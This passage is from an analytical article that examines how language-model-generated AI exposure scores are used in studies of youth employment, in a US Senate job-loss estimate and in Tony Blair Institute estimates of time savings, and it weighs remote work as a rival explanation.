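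Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, but young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose jobs at a higher rate than before. The 19% is therefore not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline.

Earlier versions of the paper reported a gap of 13% and then 16%, using a regression that adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm. The current version uses a simpler measure, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% about a year later. On that measure the gap grew by four points, not the six suggested by comparing the old 13% with the new 19%.

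The economists also used regressions to compare employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table shows the difference for 22- to 25-year-olds, in percentage points, after adjusting for other features of the occupations.

| Other features allowed for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
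| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education changes the estimates by far the most, and no estimate that does so is significant at the 5% level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this control could hide part of AI's effect, because chatbots are best at the knowledge that schools and universities teach. If graduate jobs suffered for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates that control for education are closer to the truth. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

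Among workers aged 35 to 40, there was no gap between the most and least exposed occupations. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners first, but also with any other change that hurt beginners in office jobs.

### Checks with other measures

The economists repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures, including one built from Copilot conversations. With each one, employment of young workers fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth. The finding therefore does not depend on the quirks of GPT-4's ratings. The agreement between measures is weaker evidence that AI caused the fall, because any decline in entry-level desk work would show up with all of them.

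Another, more direct check on AI's role uses Anthropic's labels for automation and augmentation in Claude conversations. In occupations one standard deviation higher in automation, employment growth was 9.8 points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, but only 0.6 points lower among workers over 50. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment. A general decline in desk work would not obviously produce this pattern. But the result depends on how accurately Claude sorts conversations. If it too readily labels requests from junior office work as automation, that error would strengthen the pattern.

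Employment in exposed occupations was also following a different trend before ChatGPT. Among young workers, it grew about 13 points more than in the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points relative to those jobs. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took relative employment in exposed jobs below its 2018–2019 level, and the fall continued after interest rates had peaked.

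The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by 2.2 points in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21.3 and 23.1 points). They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows the most exposed young workers doing much better than the least exposed. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey and advises against comparing totals across years, so part of the difference between the sources may come from that change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the size of their gap to the whole economy, and they do not claim that AI caused it.

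### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work became common shortly before chatbots did, and mostly in the same jobs. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring. They reason that firms gain less from hiring beginners who work from home, because these beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly.

Their data cover 243 million new hires, from online CVs, and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They measure AI exposure with the 2023 scores. Across occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and exposure to remote work is 0.77.

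Lambert and Schindler tested AI and remote work separately and found that, in occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one, the junior share of new hires fell by four to five percentage points more by 2025. When they put both in the same regression, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The remote-work estimate means that, compared with construction carpenters, about one in 20 new financial analyst jobs has gone to a senior worker instead of a junior one.

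A regression of this kind tends to favour whichever variable is better measured. The remote-work measure is a count of job adverts that offer remote or hybrid work, whereas the AI measure is a judgement about what software could do. In simulations, Lambert and Schindler found that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. But they simulated classical error, which is unrelated to anything else in the analysis, and errors in exposure scores are often systematic. If GPT-4 overrated some kinds of desk work and underrated others, the simulations would understate the problem.

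The choice of model may also matter more in this regression. Accounting for remote work leaves only about 40% of the variation in the exposure ranking, and Henseke and colleagues' nine models disagreed on this kind of remaining variation in the British job adverts.

Lambert and Schindler also have evidence that does not depend on AI scores. They found that, among firms and regions with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

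Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by running a similar regression on the payroll data. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after they allowed for remote work. They think the two studies' results differ because the data differ. The teams also define "junior" differently, by age in the payroll study and by position and work history in Lambert and Schindler's. A 30-year-old in a first job as an analyst could be junior in Lambert and Schindler's study but not in the payroll study.

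Other research also points to remote work. Economists at the New York Fed calculate on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

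The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have started it. But the payroll gap kept widening up to June 2026, which is harder to attribute to remote work because the shift to it mostly took place during the pandemic. Remote work could have started the decline and AI could have added to it later.

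Whether remote work or AI is the cause matters for policy. In the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*, the researchers call the problem manageable because employers can redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. Such changes would do little for young people whose entry-level work AI had taken over.

### Denmark

Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) that measured AI use directly. It linked surveys of workers' AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

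The 2023 scores had a much smaller role in this study. Humlum and Vestergaard used them to choose which occupations to track, so an error in a score would matter only if it changed whether an occupation was included. Occupations that GPT-4 wrongly rated as unexposed could have been left out, and the study then could not show whether AI had affected them.

The Danish and American results may be compatible. The American payroll gap comes from reduced hiring, which may not show up in the earnings and hours of people who already have jobs. The Danish results also end about two years after ChatGPT's release, when the American gap was smaller than it later became.

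### Rankings and levels

The studies by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Lambert and Schindler mainly rely on GPT-4 to rank occupations in roughly the right order, and the models agree fairly well on that ranking for broad groups of occupations. None of the employment studies discussed here requires an estimate of how much work AI can do.

Estimates of how many jobs AI will eliminate, or how much money it will save, depend on the absolute level of the scores. If a model scored every occupation 0.10 too high, the payroll gap would still be 19%, but an estimate of lost jobs could rise by 10 jobs for every 100 workers. Models disagree far more about levels than about rankings, and the figures that get the most attention in politics are levels.

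### The Senate estimate of 97 million jobs

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee estimated in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. The staff asked GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations. For each task, the model had to choose whether, within ten years, technology could fully automate it, partly automate it, automate it with a person involved, or not automate it. The question covered robots and other machines as well as chatbots.

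The staff then averaged the ratings into a score for each occupation, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones. They converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation. Their method section does not give the formula for the conversion, although the total depends on it. Suppose there are 100,000 clerks and 100,000 carers. Of the clerks' tasks, 60% are fully automatable and 40% partly. Of the carers' tasks, 10% are fully automatable, 40% partly and 50% not at all.

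| Weight of a partly automatable task | Clerks displaced | Carers displaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a task | 80,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| A quarter | 70,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Nothing | 60,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |

Clerks rank above carers under every rule, but the total varies by 40,000 jobs. The labels cannot show which rule is right.

The method also assumes that if a share of an occupation's tasks can be automated, a corresponding share of its jobs will be lost. If software takes over 40% of nurses' tasks, hospitals might employ fewer nurses, or the same number of nurses might spend more time with patients. The report's table lists 40% of registered nurses, about 1.3 million people, as replaced.

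The employment figures probably contain a mistake too. The table lists 1,574,601 home health aides (40%) and 973,098 personal care aides (25%) as replaced, and each pair of figures implies an occupation of about 3.9 million people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which supplied the employment data, publishes one combined total for the two occupations, so the staff seem to have counted the same people twice. This would inflate the 97 million total by 1.0 to 1.6 million jobs, a small share but more than the report's figure for software developers.

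The staff also cite the 2023 study directly, writing that 46% of jobs could have more than half of their tasks affected by future developments of language models. That figure counts tasks as fully affected even when they would require software that nobody had yet built.

The staff named the model, described the categories and the weighting, and wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen". They called the estimate one potential future and said it had all of ChatGPT's limitations. Less of this reached the public. The report's subtitle includes "Nearly 100 Million U.S Jobs", and the opening paragraph of the press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, gives the figure without mentioning ChatGPT. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) calls it a "ChatGPT-based analysis", though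 not in the headline.

### The Tony Blair Institute's savings

The British government received a more optimistic estimate, made in a similar way. In July 2024, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. Leaving out professions with severe staff shortages, such as nursing and care work, reduced the saving to a sixth. The institute valued that time at £41 billion a year, about a sixth of a £240 billion wage bill, and at £37 billion after running costs.

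The calculation depends on how much time AI saves. If AI saved a tenth of the wage bill instead of a sixth, the gross saving would be £24 billion and the net saving about £20 billion. A ranking of public-sector jobs by exposure could not show which fraction is right.

The Tony Blair Institute used ChatGPT as a form of "the wisdom of the crowd", reasoning that its training data reflect the accumulated knowledge of the world's population. But a single model gives one judgement rather than a crowd's, and whatever people have written about AI, including the hype, shapes it. The full paper explains the method, while the executive summary describes the figures as the institute's analysis and does not mention ChatGPT.

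The institute checked its method for two occupations against an empirical study of similar work. The method predicted time savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project management specialists, close to the study's findings. This is a better check than the Senate staff reported, but both are desk jobs of the kind that chatbots suit best, so it shows little about police officers or social workers. If the study was in the model's training data, the model may also have reproduced its findings instead of predicting them.

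404 Media's *AI finds that AI is great in new garbage research* reported that the institute had considered expert interviews too hard. Interviews could have caught obvious mistakes about what the jobs involve, but they would not have solved the main problem, because experts also have to guess about software that few workers have tried.

A second report, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), applied the approach to British companies. It estimated that AI could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, equal to the output of six million workers. It then used past rates at which firms have shed labour to estimate that one to three million jobs, not six million, would be displaced over the long run, with a peak of 60,000 to 275,000 a year. For comparison, Britain lost about 450,000 jobs a year over the previous decade.

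The step from time to jobs is much more careful in that range than in the Senate estimate. The range still starts from ratings made by ChatGPT, and the technical annex gives the same reasoning about crowds and the same check on two occupations. Its span of one to three million reflects uncertainty about how firms will respond, and may leave out much of the uncertainty about the ratings.

### Models that help write the task list

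Governments also use language models to help prepare lists of tasks, before anyone rates the tasks' exposure to AI. The new UK Standard Skills Classification links occupations to tasks and skills. Its developers validated, deduplicated and standardised their sources using language models and software that compares the meanings of texts, with additional manual reviews, according to the UK government's *Summary of methodology* (2026). The final list has 22,583 tasks, according to the government's *Appendix B full methodology*.

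Skills England, a government body, uses the classification in its assessments of which skills the economy needs. Its *Skills Needs Assessments technical annex* also has a separate section on how exposed occupations are to AI.

An error in these labels does far less damage than one in the Senate estimate, because nobody multiplies the labels into a number of lost jobs. But if a model wrongly merges two tasks, or treats a skilled task as a duplicate of a simple one, the mistake will affect every later score built on the list, even if later users choose a better model to rate the tasks. The developers could estimate how common such mistakes are by having people judge a random sample of the merged pairs.

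### The case for using the scores anyway

Official statistics arrive late and often lack detail. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare their payroll data with the American Community Survey only up to 2024. The monthly Current Population Survey is more recent, but it has too few young workers in each occupation to give clear results. Statistics also record job losses only after they happen, while a government planning retraining needs some idea beforehand of which occupations may lose jobs.

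Equitable Growth, a research and grant-making organisation in Washington, accepts this argument. It describes exposure scores as a useful approximation when better data are lacking, and thinks they can help governments decide where to target support. Many researchers who use the scores also state their limits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and Lambert and Schindler say theirs do not rule out strong effects of AI.

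The claim that nothing better exists is weakening. Bick and colleagues survey American workers about which tasks they use AI for, and the payroll study already combines the 2023 scores with records of Claude use. Combining measures can also help. *AI Exposure Scores* describes a study by Frank and colleagues (2025) in which no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. Governments could run experiments to find levels. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a pilot that tests people on tasks based on O*NET in a controlled setting.

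### Questions for a policymaker

Equitable Growth mainly cautions that studies linking exposure to employment usually cannot separate the effects of AI from other influences on the economy. It also warns that the scores depend on the assumptions of whoever made them, including the assumption that a chatbot can judge its own abilities. A policymaker can ask about both problems when considering a specific number.

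A policymaker should first find out whether the number relies on the scores' level or only on how they rank occupations. If it relies on the level, they should ask for the same calculation with at least two other models, because an estimate that changes severalfold with the model cannot support a budget. They should also ask for a check against timed work on a random sample of tasks. If the number relies only on the ranking, it is more useful to ask what else happened to the top-ranked occupations and whether the result holds after allowing for education and remote work.

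Anyone who converts task scores into job counts should be able to show the formula. With the formula for the Senate estimate, readers could have seen how many of the 97 million jobs came from tasks that GPT-4.1 rated as only partly automatable.

Exposure is also a poor guide to who needs help. *AI Exposure Scores* reports that Manning and colleagues found highly exposed workers to be, on average, better placed to adapt, because many have savings and transferable skills. A retraining programme that followed the exposure ranking could spend most of its money on people who would cope without help. The paper therefore suggests looking for groups of workers with high exposure and little capacity to adapt, and asking workers how their tasks are changing.

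It also recommends policies that do not depend on one forecast being right. One test is to halve the forecast and see whether the policy still makes sense. At half the estimated time savings, the Blair Institute's programme would still save around £16 billion a year after running costs, so investing in software would still make sense. The institute also mentions the option of cutting the public-sector workforce by about a million. If the government did that and AI saved only half as much time as ChatGPT had estimated, public services would be about half a million workers short.
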